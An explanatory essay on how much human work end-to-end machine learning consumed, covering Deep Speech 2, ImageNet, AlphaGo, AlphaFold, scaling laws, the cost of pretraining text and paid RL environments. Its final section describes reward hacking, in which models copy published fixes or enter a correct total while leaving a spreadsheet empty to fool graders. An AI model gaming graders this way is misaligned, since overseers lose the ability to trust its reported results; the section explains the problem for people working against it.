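# The human labour behind end-to-end machine learning, and the cost of extending it to new domains

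## What end-to-end learning is, and the argument from human labour

In end-to-end learning, engineers train one model to map raw input, such as a sound recording, to the final output, such as a transcript, with no hand-designed stages in between. The older alternative is a modular system, or pipeline, in which engineers divide the task into parts with defined interfaces and build or train each part separately. Since 2012 end-to-end learning has displaced pipelines in much of speech recognition, image recognition and translation, and the language models behind today's chatbots are its best-known products. People still dispute how much human work those successes took and how much of it must be repeated in each new field.

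Speech recognition shows the difference between the two designs. A traditional recogniser works in stages. Software cuts the recording into short slices and computes a few numbers that describe the sound in each. An acoustic model turns those numbers into phonemes, the basic units of sound (the word "cat" has three). A pronunciation lexicon maps strings of phonemes to words, and a language model picks the most likely sentence by assigning probabilities to sequences of words. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) lists as drawbacks that engineers train the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately and that people have to curate the lexicon by hand.

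Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley replaced most of that chain with a single network, described in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015). The network learned to convert a spectrogram, which records how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, into letters, or Chinese characters for Mandarin. Each training example paired a stretch of speech with its transcript, which served as the label, the correct answer that a person attaches to an example. The English system learned from 11,940 hours of speech and the Mandarin system from 9,400.

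A transcript does not show which moment of sound belongs to which letter, and sometimes the question has no good answer (where in the audio is the "k" of "knife"?). The Baidu team used a method called connectionist temporal classification to get round this. For every time slice the network gives a probability to each letter and to an extra "blank" symbol. A slice-by-slice sequence counts as valid if it turns into the transcript once repeated letters merge and the blanks drop out, so that s, blank, e, e, blank, e becomes "see". Training then raises the total probability of all the valid sequences:

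P(C | X) = Σ_A Π_t P(a_t | X)

Here X is the recording, C is the transcript, A is any valid sequence, and a_t is the symbol in A at slice t. With the sum, people no longer have to line up sounds with letters, and engineers no longer need the older recogniser that used to do it for them.

"End-to-end" is a matter of degree. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) lists eight meanings of the term, including training all parts jointly towards one objective, training from scratch, and doing without outside resources such as pronunciation dictionaries. The paper settles on an integrated model that allows joint training and avoids "separately obtained knowledge sources". Deep Speech 2 falls a little short of that standard because it uses a separate language model when choosing the final text. A modular system, meanwhile, need not be hand-coded. For years the standard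 pipeline was a "hybrid" in which a neural network served as the acoustic model and the other components were unchanged.

Large language models complicate the picture because developers train them in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of unlabelled text or other data; with text, the next word serves as the right answer. The later stages, called post-training, use demonstrations, ratings or practice tasks to make the model useful. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check of mathematics or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes post-training as "highly labour-intensive", though artificially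 generated data is reducing the labour. Companies then combine the model with other software. ChatGPT, for example, uses several models along with content filters and web access, so the product is modular even where its central model is not.

### The argument and what would refute it

The argument from human labour runs as follows, where a "domain" is a field of tasks such as transcribing Mandarin or drafting contracts.

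1. The successes of end-to-end learning used large amounts of human-made data.
2. They also took a great deal of engineering.
3. Much of the data and the engineering is specific to one domain.
4. Where data or engineering effort is scarce, modular systems do as well or better.

From these it is supposed to follow that broad capability arrives domain by domain, at a cost in labour each time.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the claim about data early and forcefully in his critique *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He called deep learning "data hungry" and pointed to the network that began the boom in 2012, which learned to sort images into about a thousand categories from roughly a million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. A system that became skilled across many fields with little or no human-made data would refute the claim. Programs that learned the board game Go by playing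 against themselves are a partial counterexample, but Go has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, and the harder test is in fields where nobody has written the rules down.

Deep Speech 2 is again a fair sample of the engineering involved. The report on it has 34 authors. They tried networks with up to 11 layers and wrote their own code for computing the training objective and managing memory on graphics processors. This work let them finish in three to five days, on 8 or 16 processors, a training run that would have taken three to six weeks on one. The premise would be doubtful if a handful of people with standard software and little tuning could regularly match the leading systems.

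The argument depends mostly on the claim that data and engineering are specific to a domain. Speech recognition supports that claim for labelled data, but much less for engineering. Amodei and colleagues complained that many parts of the older pipelines did not generalise across languages, which made it very hard to build a recogniser for a new language. Their own network went from English to Mandarin with little modification, though it still needed thousands of hours of labelled Mandarin speech.

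Marcus reported something similar from video games. DeepMind's Atari system used the same settings for a large sample of games and had no advance knowledge of their rules, so the method was general, but what it learned did not generalize. A more efficient successor mastered the brick-breaking game Breakout, then failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. To test the premise today, one can train a model in some domains and try it in another for which nobody has collected data or tuned anything. If it performs nearly as well as a purpose-built system in many such domains, the premise is false.

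The remaining premise is about modular systems. A network that goes straight from sound to words can learn only from transcribed recordings, which are far scarcer than plain text. *Modular End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Framework for Acoustic-to-word Model* (2020) splits the task into a model from sound to phonemes and a model from phonemes to words, so that the second can also train on text alone. On Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations, the split system made fewer word errors than ordinary sound-to-word models. This agrees with the usual advice to engineers to learn a task in one piece only when examples of the whole task are abundant. The premise would be refuted if an end-to-end system outperformed a modular one when both had the same small amount of data and labour.

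The survival of modular systems in industry is weaker evidence than it looks that scarce data limits end-to-end learning. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, observed that end-to-end models led most accuracy benchmarks while modular hybrid systems still ran a large proportion of commercial recognisers. Li gave practical reasons for this, such as delay, live transcription and ease of adaptation, but did not list scarce data.

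Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people keep doing the work and that the work stays expensive. If AI systems wrote the labels and did the engineering, all four premises could still be true and capability might still spread quickly. The argument also oversimplifies by treating all human-made data as a cost.

### Which labour counts as a cost

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), asked why machine learning had done so well at speech recognition and translation, which are hard, and less well at apparently easier language tasks such as sorting documents or labelling parts of speech. They attributed the difference mainly to the available data rather than to algorithms. People translate documents and caption broadcasts every day because other people need the results, so a large stock of inputs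 with correct outputs already exists "in the wild". People tag parts of speech for a living only when researchers pay for it, and the work is slow, expensive and hard for experts to agree on.

Their contrast separates by-product data, which people made for other reasons, from commissioned data, which people are paid to make for training. By-product data includes web pages, books and recorded games, while commissioned data includes labels, demonstrations, grading rules and practice tasks. Both embody human labour, often a huge amount of it. The developer has to pay for the making only of commissioned data, although collecting, cleaning and licensing by-product data also costs money. Halevy and colleagues compared the Brown Corpus, a collection of one million English words, with Google's trillion-word corpus from unfiltered web pages. The web text was full of errors and had no careful hand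 annotation, but they judged that its size more than made up for that. At the other extreme, they cited Project Halo, which encoded knowledge from a chemistry textbook in a form that a program could reason with, at $10,000 a page. Halo was not a training set, but it gives an idea of what expert knowledge can cost when someone has to write it out for a machine.

A second distinction is between a cost that developers pay once and a cost that they pay in every new domain. For n domains the total is

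total cost = F + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

where F is the one-off part and each v is what one more domain adds. In the speech example, the network design and the graphics-processor code belong to F, and the 9,400 hours of Mandarin belong to a v. An enormous F is compatible with rapid spread, provided the v's are small. So evidence that today's systems consumed vast amounts of data and effort does not by itself establish the conclusion; the argument needs the v's to be large and to stay large.

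The two distinctions do not match exactly. By-product data can be a recurring problem, since each language needs its own text and some languages have little online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems still underperform in languages less common in their training data.

Modern language models, which did not exist when Marcus's paper appeared in January 2018, have changed the balance between F and v. One of his examples was the invented word "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under the age of 21. A person grasps that from one sentence, he wrote, while deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. A current chatbot can use such a definition as soon as someone types it in. Marcus also thought that no one could learn from a training set whether to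 major in mathematics or neuroscience, but chatbots now readily give advice on that question. They can do these things because they were first pretrained on an immense quantity of text. Marcus was right that deep learning needs a lot of data, and the amount has since grown. But systems now need fewer new examples of each new concept, so his paper is poor evidence on that point about systems of 2026.

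### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known case against relying on human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a leading figure in reinforcement learning. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in what people know. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go two decades later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods defeated systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning carried the trend further. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the available computing power were fixed, which makes built-in knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system.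 But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the built-in knowledge ends up hindering progress.

Sutton can therefore grant that modular systems win when resources are scarce, since he says that building in knowledge always helps in the short term. He disagrees with the argument from labour about how long the advantage lasts.

Sutton's examples differ in how much they rely on human data. In chess and Go, computation replaced human examples through search and self-play. In speech and vision, computation replaced hand-built stages, but the training sets still came from people, and Sutton mentions "huge training sets" without asking who made them. His later position is more consistent on this point. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, the notice of a talk he gave in 2025, describes a shift from learning solely from human data to systems that learn through their own interactions.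 According to Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he regards large language models as a dead end because they cannot learn on the job. An agent that could do so would learn a new domain through its own practice, and the conclusion about labour would be false for that agent even if it held for every language model.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the human contribution had moved rather than disappeared. Image recognition relied on convolutional networks, whose design builds in the fact that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture. People chose the network and the training regime. They also assembled the training sets and specified through the labels what the system was to learn, which Brooks considered "just as much building knowledge in" as programming a stage by hand. He called it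 "sleight of hand" to count only the ingenuity a method saves and ignore what it demands elsewhere. He wanted researchers to compare the total cost of each solution.

Brooks (2025) returned to the subject in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He granted that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical in speech and vision, but pointed out that engineers still prepare the input differently for each field. Speech systems commonly receive sound that software has cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and divided into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Language models receive text in pieces called tokens, from a set of roughly 50,000 for English.

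This is good evidence that people shape every learned system, but much weaker evidence that each new domain is expensive, because most of the work Brooks lists is done only once. The same frequency bands serve any language, and a program picks the tokens from statistics of the text. The exception is his remark about labels, which concerns a recurring cost. Robot touch may be another exception because, as Brooks says, nobody has developed a tradition of recording and replaying touch as people have for sound and images, so both the by-product data and the front end are missing.

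A count of the total labour should also include the work of building modules. In *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (2021), Eric Jang, then a researcher at Google, gives the example of a robot spreading jam on toast. A programmer might write one routine to hold the bread, one to scoop and one to spread. But the toaster may be unplugged, the jar may be nearly empty, or only the end of the loaf may be left, and each surprise requires more code. Jang argues for end-to-end learning on the grounds that collecting such surprises as data, though hard, is better than trying to write them all down. In a messy domain, the work of building modules may never be finished.

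In AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, a Stanford study panel predicted in 2021 that the best systems would combine general and specialised methods. It added that deep learning's dominance might be ending, which did not happen. Its example of scarce data has held up better. Surgeons worldwide had performed only a few hundred heart-lung transplants, so there were very few cases for learning to predict their success, and spending more on labelling would not have added any.

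## The human-made data behind labelled datasets and web-scale text

Learned systems have succeeded in fields where, unlike in heart-lung transplantation, plenty of examples already existed or people created them. Four well-known cases show who made these examples: the image collection ImageNet, Baidu's Deep Speech 2, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and protein model AlphaFold. All four used large amounts of human-made data, consistent with the first premise, but how much of it people made for training varied greatly.

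### ImageNet

ImageNet is the clearest case of commissioned data. In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues, then at Princeton, set out to illustrate most of the roughly 80,000 noun concepts in WordNet with 500 to 1,000 clean photographs each. WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so a husky comes under "working dog" and a working dog under "dog".

Collecting candidate images was mostly automatic. Software sent the synonyms for each concept to several image search engines, which returned at most about a thousand pictures per query. To get more, the team added a word from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per concept on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the intended concept, so people had to sort them.

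The team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with a definition of the concept and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Workers made mistakes and disagreed over fine distinctions, so each image needed several votes, and more for a concept like "Burmese cat" than for "cat". For each concept, at least ten workers voted on a random sample of the images, and the team used those votes to calculate how likely an image was to be correct given any combination of yes and no answers. Two yes votes with no dissent meant a 97% chance for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". For the remaining images, the system collected votes until the probability passed a set threshold. A separate group of people checked 80 of the concepts and found 99.7% of the images correct.

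By the time of the 2009 paper, the collection had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. From 2012 onwards, the annual competition that made deep learning famous used only 1,281,167 training images from the collection, in 1,000 categories. These are the "roughly a million" photographs in Marcus's critique.

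Fei-Fei and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, gave the size of the workforce as 49,000 people in 167 countries between 2007 and 2010. The original plan had been to employ undergraduates. For 40,000 concepts with 10,000 candidates each, three people per image and two images a second, the work would have taken one person

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

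without sleep, or about 83 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The team also considered giving part of the job to algorithms. Fei-Fei and Deng's objection to machine-generated datasets was that they "can only match the best algorithms of the time".

New tasks needed new labels even when the photographs stayed the same. For the task of locating objects, one worker drew a box round an object, a second checked the box, and a third checked that every object had one. Workers did this for 523,966 of the competition's training images. In a harder task, systems had to find every instance of 200 kinds of object. Answering yes or no for each kind in 400,000 images would have taken 80 million answers, so the organisers had workers answer broad questions ("is there an animal?") before narrower ones.

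Even here, only the votes and boxes were commissioned. The photographers had taken their pictures for their own reasons, and WordNet dated from 1990. The finished collection was free, and according to Fei-Fei and Deng, most vision researchers went on to use the million-image part to pretrain models for other tasks. In the cost formula, labels that one group had paid for once became part of everybody's F. Yet Fei-Fei and Deng also listed imitations in other fields, including a Medical ImageNet, MusicNet, and SpaceNet for satellite pictures. People in those fields evidently thought they needed their own labels, as the argument from labour predicts.

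### Speech, Go and proteins

Amodei and colleagues trained Deep Speech 2 on existing speech collections and a larger amount of Baidu's own data. Of the 11,940 hours of English, 2,300 were telephone conversations, 960 came from audiobooks made by the volunteer project LibriVox, and 80 were readings from the *Wall Street Journal*. The other 8,600 hours (72%) and all the Mandarin data belonged to Baidu.

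Recording someone reading an existing text aloud produces labelled speech faster than transcribing a recording does, because the text serves as the label. About half of the English was read speech. Baidu paid Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe its test recordings, and they spent about 27 seconds on each clip, which typically lasted five. At that pace, the 5,900 hours of English that were not read speech would take nearly 32,000 hours to transcribe, or 16 years of full-time work.

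In 2015 the Baidu team avoided much of this by using an earlier speech model to do some of the labelling. For 3,600 hours of English and 1,400 of Mandarin, they started from long recordings with unreliable transcripts. The model matched each transcript to the sound, and software cut the recording at the silences into pieces of about seven seconds. A simple classifier then discarded pieces whose transcripts did not match the audio. Crowd workers had to transcribe only several thousand pieces to train it. In the English material, this filtering reduced the share of wrong words from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the pieces.

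In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. The human games used to train it had been played for enjoyment and recorded by online Go servers. DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of strong players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server. A faster, cruder move predictor learned from another 8 million positions from the Tygem server.

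AlphaGo combined separately trained networks with a search through possible moves, so it was not a pure end-to-end system. Its largest source of data was self-play rather than human games. The move-predicting network first learned from human games, then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself in a day. Another network learned to estimate who was winning from more than 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. That is nearly 190 self-play games for every human game on KGS. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games.

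AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which laboratories have deposited structures since 1971. The archive held more than 170,000 structures at the time, according to the article *Structural biology*. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) put the number of unique proteins at around 100,000 and write that each took months to years of painstaking work. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gives a lower count of just over 55,000 distinct proteins, presumably because it defines "distinct" more strictly. If each of those 55,000 took one person only two months, the archive represents more than 9,000 years of work.

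Of the four, this data was by far the most expensive per example, and DeepMind got it free. Biologists had already worked out the structures because they wanted to know them. Once AlphaFold had been trained on the archive, DeepMind and its partners could publish predictions for about 200 million sequences, more than a thousand for every structure in the training data.

A field without an archive like the Protein Data Bank cannot do the same, and a company that had to commission that archive from scratch would probably never have started.

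### Why the datasets had to be so large

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how quickly errors fall as a training set grows. The researchers, also at Baidu, took leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech. They trained each on random portions of a dataset, starting with a small fraction and roughly doubling it each time, and looked for the best size of model at every step. The experiments used about 50 years of time on graphics processors. In all four fields the error followed a power law,

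ε(n) = α n^(−b)

where n is the number of training examples, ε is the error on new examples, α is a constant for the task and model, and b says how steeply the error falls. To halve the error one needs k times as much data, where k^(−b) = 1/2, and so k = 2^(1/b). With b = 0.3 this gives 2^3.33, or about ten. Another halving takes another factor of ten, so a quarter of the error costs a hundred times the data.

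The exponent differs widely between fields. In the table, the last column applies the formula to the measured exponents.

| Task | Measure of error | b | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Share of wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | Share of wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | Share of wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times |
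| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy (how improbable the model found the real word) | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The last figure shows how slow the improvement is, but it is not a forecast. No one can predict text perfectly, so cross-entropy has a floor, and halving the cross-entropy may be impossible with any amount of data. Hestness and colleagues expected such a floor in most real tasks, partly because some labels are wrong. They also found that with fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, for which halving the error would take four times or twice the data, and the researchers could not explain why the measured exponents were so much smaller.

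Deep Speech 2 had shown the same pattern two years earlier. The system got 29.2% of words wrong when trained on 120 hours of English, 13.8% with 1,200 hours, and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. Amodei and colleagues summarised this as a fall of about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. That corresponds to b ≈ 0.22, which means that halving the error takes 23 times the data. But the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53% and the second by only 39%. One likely reason for the smaller second gain is that they kept the network the same size. Hestness and colleagues saw small speech networks stop improving as data increased, one at around 170 hours and another, several times larger, at around 860.

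The cost of entering a new domain thus depends heavily on how accurate the system has to be. With b = 0.3, a hundredth of the data gives about four times the error. That could be tolerable for searching recordings but unacceptable for medical dictation.

Engineering can replace some of the data. In the experiments, better network designs and training methods lowered α but did not change the exponent b, so they gave a one-time saving in data without making the curve steeper. That saving can still be large where b is small. In models that predict text one character at a time, a change of training method reduced the error by about 5%. At that exponent, the same gain would otherwise have taken about 70% more data.

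The law may also overstate the labour, because the researchers drew their subsets of the data at random. Amodei and colleagues suspected that variety in speakers, accents, background noise and microphones matters as much as hours, but they lacked the labels to test this. If they were right, carefully chosen recordings can give the same accuracy in smaller numbers. All these models also learned each task from scratch. A model that has already learned a great deal from other data through pretraining may need far fewer labels to reach the same accuracy.

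### Whether pretraining removed the labour

Pretraining removes the labelling because the answers are already in the text, but people wrote that text. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) tried to estimate the cost of that work for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

The estimate of training cost follows an existing method that adds up the cost of hardware (allowing for depreciation), electricity and, for some models, staff salaries. The estimate of data cost is what it would cost to pay people to write the same amount of coherent text from scratch. It is deliberately low, because it assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute with almost no pause for thought and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

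GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can serve as an example. OpenAI did not disclose how much text it used, but Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised in 2024, inferred about 13 trillion tokens from estimates of the computing involved. They reckon 0.8 English words to a token. The sum is then:

13 trillion tokens × 0.8 = 10.4 trillion words

10.4 trillion words ÷ 1,800 words an hour ≈ 5.8 billion hours

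5.8 billion hours × $3.85 ≈ $22 billion

Kandpal and Raffel put the cost of GPT-4's data at 300 times the cost of its training. Dividing $22 billion by 300 gives about $74 million, which agrees with the "tens of millions" of dollars they cite for training. Writing the data would take nearly three million years of full-time work. Under the original plan for ImageNet, undergraduates would have worked 167,000 hours, which would have cost about $640,000 at the same wage.

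Across all the models, the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, though the paper's own figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000 times. The ratio is an imperfect measure of labour because it rises when training gets cheaper, even if the amount of writing stays the same, and DeepSeek-V3 was known for its low training cost. For several recent models, the data would have cost more than $10 billion. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the data with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train such models. It exceeded a tenth of revenue for eight of them and total revenue for three.

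They checked the method on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose 40 million words would cost $85,560 to write at 30 words a minute. The publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing. That is 80 cents a word, and nearly 400 times the estimate. The method also gives about two hours for writing their own paper, which they note in a footnote "took considerably longer". The estimate is therefore far too low for careful writing.

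The estimate may be too high in another respect. Kandpal and Raffel define the value of a dataset as the cost of making an equally useful one, but they price one of equal length. Developers use so much web text because it is almost free. If they had to pay by the word, they would buy fewer words and choose them better. As Kandpal and Raffel point out, researchers have trained good models on small, carefully filtered selections. Nobody knows how much money this could save, but the savings would have to be very large to bring the cost of the data below the cost of training, since even the lowest ratio in the study puts the data at about ten times the cost of training.

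So the labour behind pretraining is enormous, but it does not necessarily limit progress, because the text already existed and training on it does not use it up. Developers can train the next model on the same web pages, which cover fields as different as law, cookery and organic chemistry. In the cost formula, nearly all of this text belongs to F. Its replacement value would matter for extending AI to a new field only if that field lacked suitable text and somebody had to write it.

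Kandpal and Raffel ask what companies owe writers, and discuss the view that companies owe them nothing. On this view, a model is like a software engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, makes the company's product faster and gets a promotion. The engineer does not owe the blogger a share of the raise. Opponents of compensation also fear that only the richest companies could afford it. How fast capability spreads is a separate question from which side is right about fairness.

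The price of existing text could still rise. Publishers and platforms such as Reuters, Wiley and Reddit have sold licences to AI developers, and more and more websites disallow their crawlers. When Kandpal and Raffel wrote, American courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted text is fair use. But licence prices come from bargaining and have little to do with how many hours the writing took.

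The objection is weakest where text is missing, as it is for some languages and for robot touch, or where it leaves out what a model would need to learn. Even in a well-documented profession, the public text may be only finished products. A published contract shows the agreed wording but seldom the earlier drafts or why a clause was removed. A developer who needs that material has to pay people to produce it, probably at a rate closer to the *Britannica*'s than to Kandpal and Raffel's. Ten million words at 80 cents each would cost $8 million, which is far less than the cost of training a leading model. The expense becomes prohibitive only if a new domain needs billions or trillions of words, and adapting a pretrained model should take much less.

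### How much human text is left

Free text can supply larger training sets only while there is more of it to collect. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of plain text on a page, about 7,000 bytes, and converting the total to tokens at four bytes each. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they reached a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive from which most open training sets come, has about 130 trillion. The whole web, including closed platforms and private messages, may hold 3,100 trillion.

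From experiments with filtered web text, the researchers judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the stock, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality. Developers can also train a model on the same text several times, which the researchers counted as enlarging the stock by up to five times. With both adjustments, the effective supply in the indexed web is around 400 trillion tokens. Filtering matters to the labour question because, in one case, the filtered web text trained better models than collections that people had curated by hand. This supports what Halevy and colleagues had said about messy data fifteen years earlier.

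The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full forecast, which also allows for limits on computing power, is that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. They would use it up about a year earlier if they trained their models on more text than is optimal for the computing power, as many do to make the finished model cheaper to run.

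Late 2026 is therefore at the early edge of the forecast. Outsiders cannot easily tell how close developers are, because some, including OpenAI with GPT-4, keep the size of their training sets secret. The forecast also assumes that demand for text will keep growing as it did from 2010 to 2024. If better methods let models learn more from each page, the date will be later. Villalobos and colleagues noted that better training methods had been cutting the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly through better use of data, but they could not say how much of the reduction came from using data better.

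They did not expect progress to stop when the stock ran out. Using private text from social media and messaging services could delay that point by about a year and a half, but it would seriously breach privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Model-generated text is far more plentiful. OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The evidence on its value was mixed when they wrote. Training on it had worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer, but models trained repeatedly on their own unchecked writing produced more uniform and less realistic text.

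The only remedy they dismissed was paying people to write more text. Ten million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The replacement value of text does limit the developer here, because the developer would be buying new words instead of copying old ones.

A worldwide total is a poor guide to how much text exists in any particular field. The web may hold hundreds of trillions of tokens but almost nothing on how a certain kind of insurance claim gets settled, and a developer building a system for that work would run short of text long before 2028. Villalobos and colleagues allowed that paying people to write could be worthwhile on a small scale for certain types of data, and the companies that build language models now spend heavily on it.

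## Paying experts to make tasks, grades and practice environments

Developers of language models first paid people for demonstrations and ratings. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in 2022, contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the score in reinforcement learning. The method suits short answers that a person can judge quickly. It is much less useful for teaching a model to prepare a company's accounts, because the work takes hundreds of small steps and the result can look fine when it is wrong.

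For work of that kind, laboratories now buy RL environments, simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. OpenAI's o1 model, which learned from mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, started the trend in 2024. Much of what outsiders know about the trade comes from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. These people worked at environment startups, the largest AI laboratories and newer, smaller ones. The sample is small and includes sellers, who have an interest in making the work sound difficult.

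### From attempt to weight update

The environment is the software in which the model works. Barber and Denain's examples are a copy of Excel with realistic functions and a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and search filters. In the Airbnb copy, the model receives a structured description of the page and responds with actions, such as clicking a button or typing into a field.

A task consists of an instruction and a grader. In the Excel copy, the instruction might be to turn a sheet of raw data into a pivot table that summarises revenue by region. In the Airbnb copy, it might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for certain dates.

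The model then attempts the same task many times, say 64, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. The grader scores each one. For the pivot table, it compares the result with a reference solution that somebody prepared, and for the Airbnb search, it checks the final answer. When a task has no single right answer, as with a legal memo, the grader may be another language model that marks the work against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain.

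Finally, the training software uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. One common family of methods compares the attempts at a task with each other. In the simplest version, the size and direction of the adjustment for attempt i depend on

A_i = r_i − r̄

where r_i is the score of that attempt and r̄ is the average score of all attempts at the task. If one attempt in 64 succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the successful attempt gets 63/64 and each failure gets −1/64. If all 64 fail, or all 64 succeed, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing.

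Laboratories also use environments to test models and to collect successful attempts for models to imitate. Imitation needs only one good attempt at each task, so it is practical where a reliable grader would be hard to build. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one.

### Why tasks need careful work

Because a uniform result teaches nothing, a task is useful only within a certain range of difficulty. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all succeed with probability p^k and all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of a mixed result is therefore

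1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

With 64 attempts, a task that the model solves 2% of the time gives a mix of successes and failures about 73% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of a mix falls to 6%, and the other 94% of the time the laboratory pays for 64 failed attempts and gets nothing from them. It would take nearly 1,300 attempts to raise that chance to 73%. Several of Barber and Denain's informants therefore wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

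A success rate of zero could mean that a task is very hard or that it is impossible, for instance because a file is missing. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. That means paying another expert to do the whole task again to confirm that it is possible.

The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model solves 99.9% of the time is as useless as one that it solves 0.1% of the time. Laboratories may drop a task well before its success rate reaches 99.9%. One informant suggested dropping it at around 70%, when repeated attempts will still almost certainly include both successes and failures but the model can learn more from harder tasks. Buyers therefore want tasks of varying difficulty, including some that the model cannot do yet but will be ready for later in training.

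In the cost formula, v, the cost of adding a domain, is therefore not always a single payment. Tasks become too easy as the model improves, and further progress in the same field requires harder ones. Environments last longer. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that laboratories buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models. A developer who is satisfied with the model's level in a field can also stop buying tasks for it, and tasks that have become too easy are then a sign that the spending succeeded.

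### Graders that models can game

A grader measures something close to what the buyer wants, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. In programming tasks, a model may search for a published solution or open later versions of the project that already contain the fix. In a spreadsheet task, if the grader checked only the grand total, a model could type in the right number and leave the rest of the table empty.

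Hard tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model solves a task as intended in 0.1% of attempts and finds a shortcut in 2%. About 95% of the rewarded attempts would then use the shortcut, so training would mostly teach the shortcut.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. It was still a top priority even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations", since people have to find out how a model gets round the grader, fix the flaw and try again. Some graders are too crude even when models don't exploit them. For example, many programs can pass the same set of tests, but the results don't show which of them another engineer would want to maintain. One laboratory researcher also complained that many environments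 were useless because sellers had used AI to throw together buggy copies of websites.

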